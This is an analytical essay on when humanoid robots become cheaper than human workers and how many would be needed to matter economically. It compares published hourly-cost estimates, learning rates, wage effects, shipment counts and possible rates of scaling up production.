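Suppose a robot works 5,000 hours a year, or about 14 hours a day, and lasts three years. Maintenance costs 33% of its price each year, and each hour of work costs $0.03 for electricity, $10 for computing and $3 for supervision. These figures are illustrative, although those for lifetime, maintenance, electricity and computing come from Todd.

If the robot costs $100,000, the purchase price comes to $6.67 an hour and maintenance to $6.60. The other items bring the total to $26.30 per operating hour. The cost per human-equivalent hour is the same if the robot works as fast as a person, but about $53 if it works at half that speed.

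The table compares this robot and some cheaper ones with three workers, who cost their employers $30, $10 and $5 an hour including taxes and benefits.

| Robot price | Computing per hour | Supervision per hour | Speed relative to a person | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Workers it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 | $3 | Same | $26 | $30 |
| $100,000 | $10 | $3 | Half | $53 | None |
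| $20,000 | $10 | $3 | Half | $31 | None |
| $20,000 | $3.33 | $3 | Half | $18 | $30 |
| $20,000 | $3.33 | $3 | Same | $9 | $30 and $10 |
| $20,000 | $0.37 | $1 | Same | $4 | All three |

P clearly has no single date, even for one robot doing one job.

The cheaper robot reaches $18 because the cost of computing falls by two-thirds, which takes one year at the rate Todd assumes. Even if computing were free, a robot working at half speed would still cost more than $11, because supervision alone costs $6 per human-equivalent hour. The $10 worker would remain cheaper until the robot worked faster or needed less supervision.

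### Published estimates of the hourly cost

Todd expects a humanoid to cost less than $1 an hour eventually, and plausibly less than 20 cents. He starts from a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years, which costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles this. For computing, he starts at $10 an hour, based on 180,000 tokens (word fragments) at the prices of OpenAI's o1 model. He reasons that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens of text a minute, and that video or cross-checking might require ten times as many. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so after six years the $10 falls to between one and two cents.

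Todd's arithmetic is fine, but it assumes a robot that works at human speed without supervision. Cutting its hours to 5,000 a year, halving its speed and adding $3 for supervision raises the cost per human-equivalent hour from 80 cents to nearly $9. Todd says he is describing a robot that can truly substitute for a worker, so his figure fits a time well after C, when robots have become fast and dependable as well as capable.

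Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks counts only the purchase price. With the illustrative running costs and computing at $10 an hour, the robot would take about five months to pay for itself at human speed. At half speed it would never pay for itself, because it would produce $15 worth of work an hour and cost $15 an hour to run.

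Around 2024, Benjie Holson worked out a much less favourable case for robots in his newsletter, General Robots. He assumed a $60,000 robot that lasts three years, so the hardware costs $20,000 a year. Two repairs a year, including the work lost while the robot is away, cost $4,000. Remote helpers and part of an on-site technician's time add $2,000. The total is $26,000 a year, while a person working the same shifts at $30 an hour costs $75,000, so the robot looks like an excellent investment.

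Holson then made two deductions that removed most of the benefit. First, he expected robots to take three times as long as people, and even that was a projection a few years ahead. At Everyday Robots, part of Google X, his team had worked hard to speed up table-wiping and got it down to about 45 seconds. A person he timed did a better job in 4.5 seconds. He also subtracted 15% because a warehouse worker who runs out of orders to pick will fold boxes, while a robot stands idle unless someone has taught it to fold boxes too. After both deductions, the robot did $21,000 worth of work a year at a cost of $26,000. In the formula, that is about $10 per robot-hour and $37 per human-equivalent hour.

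Small changes reverse Holson's result. If the robot worked at half human speed instead of a third, it would produce about $32,000 a year and beat the person. But if it cost $120,000, which he thought likely for a company aiming at $60,000, it would have to reach 72% of human speed.

The remaining two estimates come from firms with a commercial interest in humanoids. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, advises manufacturers and suppliers on how to enter the market. It projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for an advanced humanoid priced at $20,000 to $30,000. The investment bank William Blair expects the same price range but says only that operating costs could fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. Its page directs investors to the bank's own research on humanoids.

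The robot's price does not explain why Roland Berger puts the cost at $2 an hour and William Blair puts it at under $10. A $25,000 robot that works for 15,000 hours costs $1.67 an hour to buy. That leaves 33 cents of Roland Berger's $2 for repairs, electricity, computing and supervision, so its figure requires either a much longer working life or remarkably low running costs. William Blair does not give the assumptions needed to check its figure.

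Much of the disagreement disappears when the same assumptions are applied to every robot. The last column below uses the illustrative hours, lifetime, maintenance and supervision for each robot, and assumes that computing costs $3.33 and that the robot works at half human speed.

| Source | Robot price | Published figure | Cost per human-equivalent hour under common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
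| Todd | $10,000 | Eventually under $1 an hour | $15 |
| Roland Berger | $20,000–30,000 | About $2 an hour | $18–21 |
| William Blair | $20,000–30,000 | Under $10 an hour by the early 2030s | $18–21 |
| Binder | $30,000 | Repaid in six weeks | $21 |
| General Robots | $60,000 | $26,000 a year, or about $37 per human-equivalent hour | $29 |

The published figures differ by a factor of about forty, but only by a factor of two when restated under common assumptions. Those assumptions may be wrong, but the authors disagree far less about the price of a robot than about how hard, how fast and how independently it will work.

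### What robots cost now, and how quickly that could change

Humanoid prices vary widely in 2026. Unitree sells its G1 for around $13,500, but it is the size of a child. William Blair puts the current unit cost of a humanoid at $100,000, and Edwards reports that one leading developer puts its own at several hundred thousand dollars. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000, while the industry's long-term target is under $20,000.

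Actuators, the units that move the joints, make up 40–60% of the cost of parts in McKinsey's breakdown. Sensors account for 10–20%, computing for 10–15%, and the battery and frame for 5–10% each. Motors, batteries and power electronics should get cheaper fairly easily because electric cars use similar ones. The cost of parts that carmakers don't buy in bulk is harder to reduce. Only a few firms make the compact strain-wave gearboxes that many humanoids have in their joints, and expanding production requires special tooling and long testing. Suppliers won't invest in this without large orders, which customers won't place until robots are cheaper.

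Roland Berger expects the parts of an advanced humanoid to cost about $11,000 by 2035, including $4,000 for the actuators in the body and $1,400 for the hands. Hands are a particular worry because advanced ones now last less than a year in volume use. Replacing them every year at $1,400 would add only 28 cents an hour to the robot's cost, but at ten times that price it would add $2.80, which is more than Roland Berger's hourly figure for the whole robot.

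Forecasters usually get from today's price to a lower one with a learning rate. Todd assumes that cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, as it did for solar power. After ten doublings, cost is 0.8¹⁰ of its original level, or about 11%, so production grows about a thousandfold while cost falls about tenfold. That takes a humanoid from $100,000 to around $10,000. (Learning rates normally refer to the total number ever made, whereas Todd counts yearly output, but the two grow together if output rises steadily.)

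The result depends heavily on the rate. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Over the same ten doublings, a 5% rate would leave the robot at $60,000, while a 40% rate would bring it down to $600. The starting cost is also uncertain. Holson asked his company's lead mechanical engineer what a humanoid would cost in quantities of 10,000, and she guessed $150,000, or $120,000 with a lot of effort.

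Todd also suggests that the price could eventually fall to about $2,000, because a humanoid contains a tenth of the material in a car. His initial estimate is $1,000, which he doubles in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make. Comparing machines by weight seems optimistic, since a precision gearbox costs far more per kilogram than a car door.

Once a robot is cheap enough, further price cuts make little difference. The $20,000 robot costs $15.68 an hour to run with computing at $10 an hour, and only $2.65 of that is purchase price and maintenance. If it works at half human speed, halving its price would save less than $3 per human-equivalent hour, while doubling its speed would save almost $16.

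### Why the price may not follow the cost

A learning rate describes the cost of making a robot, but employers pay the market price. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to make, works as fast as a $30-an-hour person and needs $3.33 of computing and $3 of supervision an hour. After running costs, it saves its owner about $22 an hour, or roughly $335,000 over 15,000 hours. An employer would pay up to that amount rather than hire a person. While robots are scarce, buyers could bid the price up to many times the production cost.

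Binder expects that after AGI, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Robot labour would then reach parity later at market prices than at production cost, so forecasters should say which one they mean.

A robot's price can also be lower than the cost of making it. Roland Berger recommends that robot makers offer early customers favourable prices in exchange for access to real factories, where the robots can gather training data. A low price on those terms is weak evidence that robots can be made cheaply.

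Trade policy makes robot prices vary by country. According to Edwards, the US Federal Communications Commission has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds. Roland Berger estimates that export controls and similar rules double or triple the cost of critical components. P could therefore come earlier in China than in the United States for the same robot and the same wage.

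### Automation that is possible but doesn't pay

Computer vision is a precedent for a long gap between C and P. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 414 tasks in American businesses that a vision system could in principle take over, such as checking products for defects. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the wages the system would save over five years.

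Vision tasks account for 1.6% of the pay in American businesses outside farming. At the costs of the time, firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks that made up only 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of the total. The main obstacle was the fixed cost of engineering, which the researchers put at $1.77 million to build a system and about $240,000 a year to maintain it.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that did the checking would save $14,000 a year, or about $65,000 over five years after allowing for interest, but engineering the system would cost nearly $2.9 million. If that cost halved every year, the bakery would have to wait five or six years for the system to be worth buying, and some tasks would not be worth automating even with a system that cost $1,000. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian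 (2025), in *Discussion*, cite the same research for the claim that people would remain cost-effective at some vision tasks for decades even if costs halved annually. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the researchers predict an initial wave of automation, then a slower phase in which automating the remaining tasks requires large cost reductions or new business models.

The 23% is a model estimate, not a count of what firms did. It has some historical support, since the researchers' measure explained about 11% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations from 2010 to 2020. That is a small share, but at least as much as the other measures of automation risk they tested explained.

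Whether robots will follow the same pattern depends on how AGI changes the cost of integration. The bakery can't justify a vision system because engineers would have to build it for one small part of the job. A robot that could do everything the bakers do could replace $240,000 a year in wages, and if an AGI could learn the job by watching, there might be no engineering project to pay for. A robot that could only check the flour would have the same problem as the vision system, and would also need a body. So the precedent applies most to robots that reach C one task at a time.

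Even when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share of vision work worth automating rose only to 49%. Sharing systems between firms would help more. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimates that automation is worthwhile for about 11% of vision-related compensation when each firm builds its own system, and for far more when one system serves the whole economy. The makers of a general-purpose robot would presumably share its software across firms in this way.

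### The cheapest alternative may not be a person

Li and colleagues also found that the cheapest arrangement is often for AI to do part of a task and a person to do the rest. Good accuracy is relatively cheap, but the last improvements towards perfection can cost orders of magnitude more. A robot might carry plasterboard upstairs and hold it in place while a person fits it around the pipes. Robots would then do profitable work long before they could replace the plasterer, so P comes much later for whole jobs than for the easier tasks within them. Having people supervise robots is another way to divide the work.

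A humanoid may also cost more per task than a specialised robot. Edwards reports that the best humanoid demonstrations sort around 1,000 parcels an hour in controlled conditions, whereas specialised robots sort between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. If the two cost the same per hour, the humanoid costs up to three times as much per parcel. He adds that a robot costing several hundred thousand dollars only makes sense if it works around the clock, and a company with that much work can buy a specialised system instead. Edwards has a stake in this comparison because he co-founded Plus One Robotics, which makes parcel-handling systems, but customers can easily check the throughput figures.

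P covers robots of any shape, so parcel sorting might reach parity through a specialised machine even if nobody buys a humanoid for it. A humanoid would have the advantage where no single task could keep a specialised machine busy. Roland Berger gives the example of a robot that loads a machine on one shift and helps in the logistics area on the next.

### Wages may move after AGI

The comparison so far assumes that human wages stay fixed, which is hard to defend if AGI has just arrived. Suppose a robot costs $18 per human-equivalent hour and manual workers cost $30. If millions of office workers lose their jobs and compete for manual work, wages might fall to $15, and people would become cheaper than the robot again. If manual labour instead becomes scarce in a booming economy, its cost might rise to $60, and even the slow $100,000 robot, at $53 per human-equivalent hour, would be worth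 buying.

In economic theory, automation can either raise or lower wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models work as a set of tasks that need different amounts of computing, and finds that automation first raises wages and then lowers them. While people still have many tasks left to do, cheap machine output can make their work more valuable. When few tasks are left, too many people compete for them and wages fall. Manual workers' wages could be either rising or falling when AGI arrives. Binder leans towards them rising for a while, since he thinks the boom might draw more people into factories.

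Wages also depend on which parts of a job machines do. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert part. An electrician who once diagnosed faults might instead follow an AI's instructions about which wire to move, and earn less. A robot would then have to cost less than that lower wage to be cheaper than her.

Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* poses a more awkward problem for the definition of P. In the model's long run, the wage for work that machines also do settles at the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. If robots get cheaper, these wages fall too, so a person and a robot always cost the same. In some less essential work, so many people are available that their wages stay below the cost of automation, and no robot ever replaces them. A forecaster who compares the cost of robots with current wages could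 therefore find that the two stay equal indefinitely in the first kind of work and never reach parity in the second. Fixing the worker's cost in advance, for example at its inflation-adjusted level in the year AGI arrives, is more informative.

Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than they were before AGI, but Thompson and colleagues consider this much less certain. They also relay his point that wages adjust smoothly if computing is the scarce resource, but abruptly if work is held up by an ability AI still lacks. If manual work is waiting on robotics, wages could fall suddenly after C, delaying parity against current wages just as the robots became available.

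### If physical work needs too much computing

In Restrepo's model, AGI can do all work, including physical work, but he notes that automation can be feasible without being worthwhile. Each task ω requires α(ω) units of computing to replace one unit of human work. A firm automates a task only when α(ω) times the price of computing is less than the wage, so people keep doing tasks with a large enough α(ω).

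In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) argues that α is much larger for physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers struggle with perception and movement, which people find easy, but can easily do much of what people find hard. Bara estimates that language models need 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second for reasoning, and that robots need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for dexterous handling or navigation. Suppose an essential physical task takes L hours of human work a year and the world's computing can never exceed Q. If α × L is greater than Q, there isn't enough computing to replace all the workers, so some keep their jobs permanently.

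In an extreme version, computing grows without limit but α is infinite for some essential physical task. If cognitive and physical work combine so that physical work always earns a fixed share of income, β, people keep earning that share forever. Neither P nor C ever arrives for that task, because this version assumes it can't be automated.

The version with a large but finite α is more useful, because C can pass while people remain cheaper. For example, Bara assumes an α of 10²¹ operations per hour of human work and computing that grows about 22% a year, and finds that physical work becomes automatable after 92 years. However, the calculation treats an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity, 10²² operations per second, as 10²² per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting the units shortens the wait to about six years.

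Six years is not a forecast either, because the example has only half a million full-time workers. With a billion manual workers, the corrected wait would be about 44 years if robots never used computing more efficiently, or less than seven years if their efficiency tripled every year, as Todd assumes for AI in general. All of these figures are calculated as if the world's entire AI capacity were used for moving things around.

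An α of 10²¹ operations per hour is also close to the top of Bara's range. Roland Berger estimates that a humanoid needs upwards of 200 trillion (2 × 10¹⁴) operations per second on board, which is below the bottom of that range. Current humanoids are far less dexterous than people, and matching human hands may take much more computing, but Bara's high figure would apply only if it took thousands of times more.

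## Deployment scale: how many robots would matter to the economy

The deployment-scale date, S, is undefined without a threshold for when robots matter to the economy. Forecasters may set that threshold at the point where robots do a stated share of the world's physical work, visibly change wages or output, make the whole economy grow faster, or make human labour unnecessary for production. Depending on the threshold, the number of robots required could range from a hundred thousand or fewer to more than a hundred million.

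In the examples that follow, a robot works 5,000 hours a year, as in the earlier cost calculation, and a person works 2,000. A robot working at human speed therefore does the work of two and a half people.

### What "enough to matter" can mean

The easiest threshold to state is a share of physical labour hours, such as 10%. Robots could reach 10% by doing a tenth of every job or all of a few easy jobs, so we can infer little from a low share about what kinds of robot the economy needs. To reach 90%, robots would have to cook, farm, nurse and repair things in roughly the proportions that people do now.

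The forecaster also has to say which hours count. An excavator already does the work of many people with shovels, so counting all physical work would include work done by machines that have existed for a century. It is more useful to take the work people did by hand in a fixed year, such as the year AGI arrives, and measure how much of it robots have taken over. This also leaves out new work, such as nightly sweeping of a car park that nobody used to sweep.

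Wages can change with far fewer robots if the robots all do the same job. Suppose a country has a million warehouse pickers, and firms buy 100,000 picking robots that work at human speed. The robots do the work of 250,000 people, a quarter of the occupation, so pickers' wages would probably fall. The same robots do only 0.005% of the work of the world's 5 billion workers, too little to notice in global figures. Total output is harder to change than wages in one job. If the displaced pickers find no other work, the country ships about as many parcels as before, at lower cost.

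Faster growth requires a robot workforce that keeps expanding, since replacing a fixed number of workers raises output only once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the world's workers work about 10 trillion hours a year. If 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, roughly what economists assume when wages make up 60% of income, an extra percentage point of growth takes about 1.7% more labour every year, or 167 billion hours in the first year. At human speed, that means adding 33 million robots in the first year and slightly more in each year after it, as well as replacing those that wear out. This assumes that the extra hours are as productive as the average human hour and ignores whatever AGI contributes without a body.

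The kind of work robots do matters more when deployment is measured by its effect on growth than by share of labour. Robots that build factories, power plants and other robots increase what the economy can make the next year, but robots that wait on tables do not. Binder's self-expanding economy needs plenty of factory, construction and repair work but almost no waiters or carers. If a country's robots did a tenth of its physical work, all of it in restaurants and care homes, its economy might grow no faster than before.

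Production without human labour depends more on whether robots can do every job than on how many robots there are. A hundred million factory robots would not be enough if only people could repair the power lines. A much smaller number might be enough if they covered every job in a small but complete industrial economy, from mining to chipmaking. Cotra's threshold requires this kind of complete coverage. Growth does not. If people still did 1% of the work, the same number of workers could support up to a hundred times as much production.

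### Forty million robots a year

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI "that can quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Because the organisers were mainly interested in existential risk, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to require that such systems exist and be at work on a large scale by 2043. They called these systems "transformative AGI".

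The two forecasters set a cost limit of $25 an hour, which covers the computing, a share of the cost of training the AI, and a robot body for any task that needs one. More than 90% of the world's workers earn less than that. The forecasters chose a high limit because they didn't want their argument to depend on a technicality about cost, and because wages might rise by 2043.

Many impressive achievements would fail to meet this definition:

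- self-driving vehicles that take over every driving job
- warehouses that run with almost no staff
- AGI as intelligent as a person that needs enormous amounts of computing
- AGI-controlled robots that can do most manual jobs but cost too much to replace most low-paid workers
- a clear trend towards cheap, capable robots that have not yet transformed the world

The robots in the fourth example have passed C, and even P if they are compared with a well-paid worker, but they don't count as transformative.

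Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI needs robot bodies because AGI that existed only in data centres and cost $25 an hour would undercut few workers. Most workers earn less than that, and most of those who earn more don't work entirely on computers. This argument depends on the price staying near $25, because at $1 an hour AGI could replace a great many office workers without robots.

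"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 60% probability to the robotics step, which requires cheap and capable robots to be available at scale by 2043, assuming that the AI has been invented and is cheap to run. Multiplying this by the probabilities of nine other steps gives 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043. Setting the robotics step to 100%, as the paper suggests for readers who think bodies are unnecessary, raises the total only to about 0.7%. The step requiring cheap enough computing, at 16%, lowers the total far more than robotics does.

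The forecast now mainly shows how robotics looked in 2023. Tesla's Optimus then struggled to shuffle across a room, and Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, assembled its robots by hand. Koetsier's *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* reports that Agibot, a Shanghai company, has since shipped as many humanoids in three months as in its previous three years. The paper's arithmetic holds up better than its probabilities because it doesn't depend on the state of robotics in any particular year.

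It starts from AGI doing the work of 10% of the world's workers, and assumes that 80% of this work needs a body:

500 million workers × 2,000 hours × 80% = 800 billion hours a year

800 billion hours ÷ 20,000 hours per robot = 40 million new robots a year

The 10% and 80% are illustrative round numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 20,000-hour lifetime on those of other machines. A long-haul truck lasts about 12,000 hours, a tractor between 4,000 and 10,000, and a computer-controlled milling machine about 30,000 before nearly everything but its frame needs replacing. They allow $10 of the $25 an hour for the body, which over 20,000 hours pays for a $200,000 robot. William Blair estimates that a humanoid now costs half that.

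Forty million is a flow. It is the number that factories must make each year to replace robots as they wear out, once enough are at work. The stock depends on how much each robot does in a year:

Robots needed = hours of human work to replace ÷ (hours each robot works in a year × its output relative to a person)

If each robot works 5,000 hours a year at human speed, doing 800 billion hours of work a year takes 160 million robots. Each robot lasts four years, so 40 million must be made each year to keep the number steady. If the robots work at half human speed, the same work takes 320 million robots, and 80 million must be made each year.

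A shorter lifetime raises the flow of new robots needed but doesn't change the stock. If robots last 15,000 hours, as in the cost example, 160 million of them can still do the work, but factories have to make 53 million a year. The stock depends heavily on the share of work the forecaster chooses. At human speed, doing the physical part of 1% of the world's jobs would take 16 million robots, and doing the physical part of all jobs would take 1.6 billion.

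The paper also has a threshold based on output, which starts from a guess that world GDP might reach $200 trillion in 2042. A tenth of that is $20 trillion, which at $25 an hour is the value of 800 billion hours of work. This matches the earlier figure only by coincidence, because these hours include work that AGI does without a body. If 80% of the hours needed robots, 128 million robots working at human speed would be enough. So "10% of the economy" takes 160 million robots if it means 10% of workers and 128 million if it means 10% of GDP.

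### How many robots there are, and who buys them

Most robots at work in 2026 are not humanoids. The table's 2025 figures come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), both by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock hits 5 million milestone* describes what the new industrial robots do.

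| Kind of robot | Number | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use; more than 600,000 installed in 2025 | Handling materials and tending machines (59% of new robots), welding and soldering (16%) |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | Transport and logistics (47%), then hospitality and cleaning |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Mostly household jobs |
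| Full-size humanoids for professional use | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Pilot projects, research and AI training data |

The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not extrapolate them to the whole industry, so total sales were probably higher. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, while American factories installed about 38,500. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026.

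Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 and expects over 50,000 for the whole year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

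Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which makes legged robots, objects when Agibot counts wheeled robots with human-like torsos. The federation doesn't require legs, but its count of 7,000 includes only robots taller than 140 cm, which leaves out Unitree's child-sized G1.

Most of the customers also seem to be in China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites IDC's count of more than 19,000 robots for the country. Koetsier's headline puts China's share of the market at 95%, so the 77.9% probably refers to robots delivered in China and the 95% to robots from Chinese makers.

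Few of these humanoids do factory work. According to Counterpoint figures reported in Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026), 33.6% of shipments went to entertainment and performance, 27% to research and the production of training data, 19% to guiding visitors or customers, 12.8% to manufacturing, and 4.9% to logistics.

Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70% of shipments, which appears to contradict this, but it and Counterpoint may be using different categories for much the same robots. Renting out a robot to dance at a shopping centre, for example, is a commercial use. If entertainment and guiding both count as commercial, Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics also add up to 70%.

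*Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives more detail on the customers. Companies that rent out robots for shows are important customers for Agibot's small X2, while Unitree's G1 sells mainly for research and teaching. Leju, which shipped 650 humanoids in the half-year, supplies centres that collect training data. Manufacturers are customers too. Agibot has robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and the battery maker CATL has accepted a production line that uses wheeled, two-armed robots from Galbot. UBTech, which sells mostly to car and electronics makers, has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S humanoids to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000.

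A robot sold for industrial or professional use may do no productive work. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said research institutions and companies gathering AI training data bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Carmakers, important early customers, typically had fewer than a hundred in their plants, and some had fewer than ten, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

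### Why the number of robots can mislead

People bought 34.2 million household robots in 2025, which brought the world close to 40 million robots a year, but these machines clearly do not do 10% of the world's work. A robot count is useful only when converted into hours of human work replaced.

By Counterpoint's breakdown, about 3,900 of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and logistics. If they all worked 5,000 hours a year at half human speed, they would do the work of about 4,900 people. That estimate is probably too high, because many industrial humanoids are still in pilot projects. The 800-billion-hour threshold is equivalent to the work of 400 million people. Humanoids that gather training data may bring C closer, but they hardly count towards S until they or their successors do useful work.

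Supervision can cancel out the labour that robots save. The International Federation of Robotics notes that humanoids often still require teleoperation. If each of 160 million robots needed an operator whenever it was running, the robots would need 400 million full-time operators, as many people as they replaced. At half human speed, the same work would take 320 million robots and 800 million operators, so the robots would use more labour than they saved. With one operator for every ten robots at human speed, 40 million people could supervise the work of 400 million. But even robots with one operator each could affect wages, because someone in a poor country could use one to do a job in a rich country.

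Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, over forty times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint counted for the first half of 2026. Amazon's robots move goods around the building, which could greatly affect the wages of people who used to carry those goods. An economy built for growth would also need similar machines to carry parts between factory stations. But a million more of them would not help to wire a building or fix a pump. Amazon's robots could therefore be enough to pass a wage threshold in one occupation while barely advancing production without human labour.

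The number of industrial arms today may understate how much work they could do after AGI. If AGI could plan new movements for them, as Binder expects, many existing arms could take on other jobs. Working 5,000 hours a year at human speed, all 5 million would do 25 billion hours of work, or about 3% of the 800 billion hours. Since they are already in factories, where Binder's self-expanding economy needs half of its manual work, they would contribute more to growth than that 3% suggests.

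## How long production would take to reach that scale

Suppose factories make 50,000 robots in the first year, roughly what Counterpoint expects for humanoids in 2026, and multiply their output by the same factor g every year after that. If no robot ever wears out, the stock after n years is

50,000 × (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

The table applies this formula to two robot stocks. At human speed, 20 million robots could do the physical part of a little over 1% of the world's jobs. At half human speed, 320 million robots could do the physical part of 10% of jobs. The growth rates are illustrative.

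| Growth in output each year | Time to 20 million robots | Time to 320 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 8.6 years | 12.6 years |
| Triples | 6.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Grows tenfold | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |

The growth rate matters much more than the threshold. Raising the threshold sixteenfold adds four years if output doubles every year, and little more than one if it grows tenfold every year. The starting point matters even less. According to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, China alone expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Starting from 100,000 a year instead of 50,000 saves one year with doubling and less than four months with tenfold growth.

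If each robot lasts three years, the stock consists of the robots made in the last three years. Retirement makes little difference while output grows fast. If output doubles every year, seven-eighths of all the robots ever made are less than three years old, so retirement delays reaching 320 million robots by only about ten weeks. If output grows 30% a year, a rate that Todd thinks many large companies have sustained, retirement adds more than two years, raising the total from about 29 years to about 31. Retirement matters most once output stops growing, because the stock then soon levels off.

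### Converting car factories

Todd's fastest scenario relies on factories that already exist. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. Todd assumes that half the capacity is lost in the conversion:

135 billion kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. He starts from 10,000 robots a year, so output would have to grow tenfold every year to reach a billion in five years. If nobody converts the car factories, he expects a much slower expansion. There were many years in which Tesla more than doubled its car production, and if robot output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to reach a billion.

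Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history, which would shorten the 17 years to between about 1.7 and 8.5 years.

The war is weaker support for tenfold growth than it first appears. A reader who replied to Todd accepted the comparison and, after a quick look at the data, thought combat aircraft output had grown about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. The reader still guessed that robot production could reach a billion a year within five years. But if robots followed the aircraft pattern, two years of tenfold growth would bring output to a million a year, and reaching a billion would take another ten years of doubling, for a total of 12 years.

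Weight is also a doubtful measure of a factory's capacity to make robots, since much of the difficulty is in small, precise parts. Floor space gives a lower figure. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate. The 0.09 figure is a projection based on 60% of the output that Agility Robotics plans for its factory, which currently makes a few hundred robots a year.

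Making 80 million robots a year would keep 240 million in use if each lasted three years. The harder problem would be supplying converted car factories with robot parts.

### Growing from today's supply of parts

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks at a fraction of a worker's cost, so that orders are almost unlimited. They estimate how fast production could increase, first from past growth rates and then from what factories and suppliers could physically deliver.

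By their count, the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't trust this figure, because it is easy to double a tiny number and because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They consider the trend for four-legged robots, which buyers use for inspection and security, more reliable. Output of those reached about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every ten months.

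They then looked at how much faster factories have grown when a war or similar emergency suddenly raised demand.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
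| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

None of these industries came close to growing tenfold every year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 11 years at the growth rate of fighter plane production, and seven and a half years at that of synthetic rubber. A robot that can replace a worker might attract far more money than any of these products did, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

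In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by between 1.4 and 2.2. To apply this to humanoids, they suppose that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027. They expect output by then to be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The surge would raise this growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. By the end of 2030, factories would be making roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

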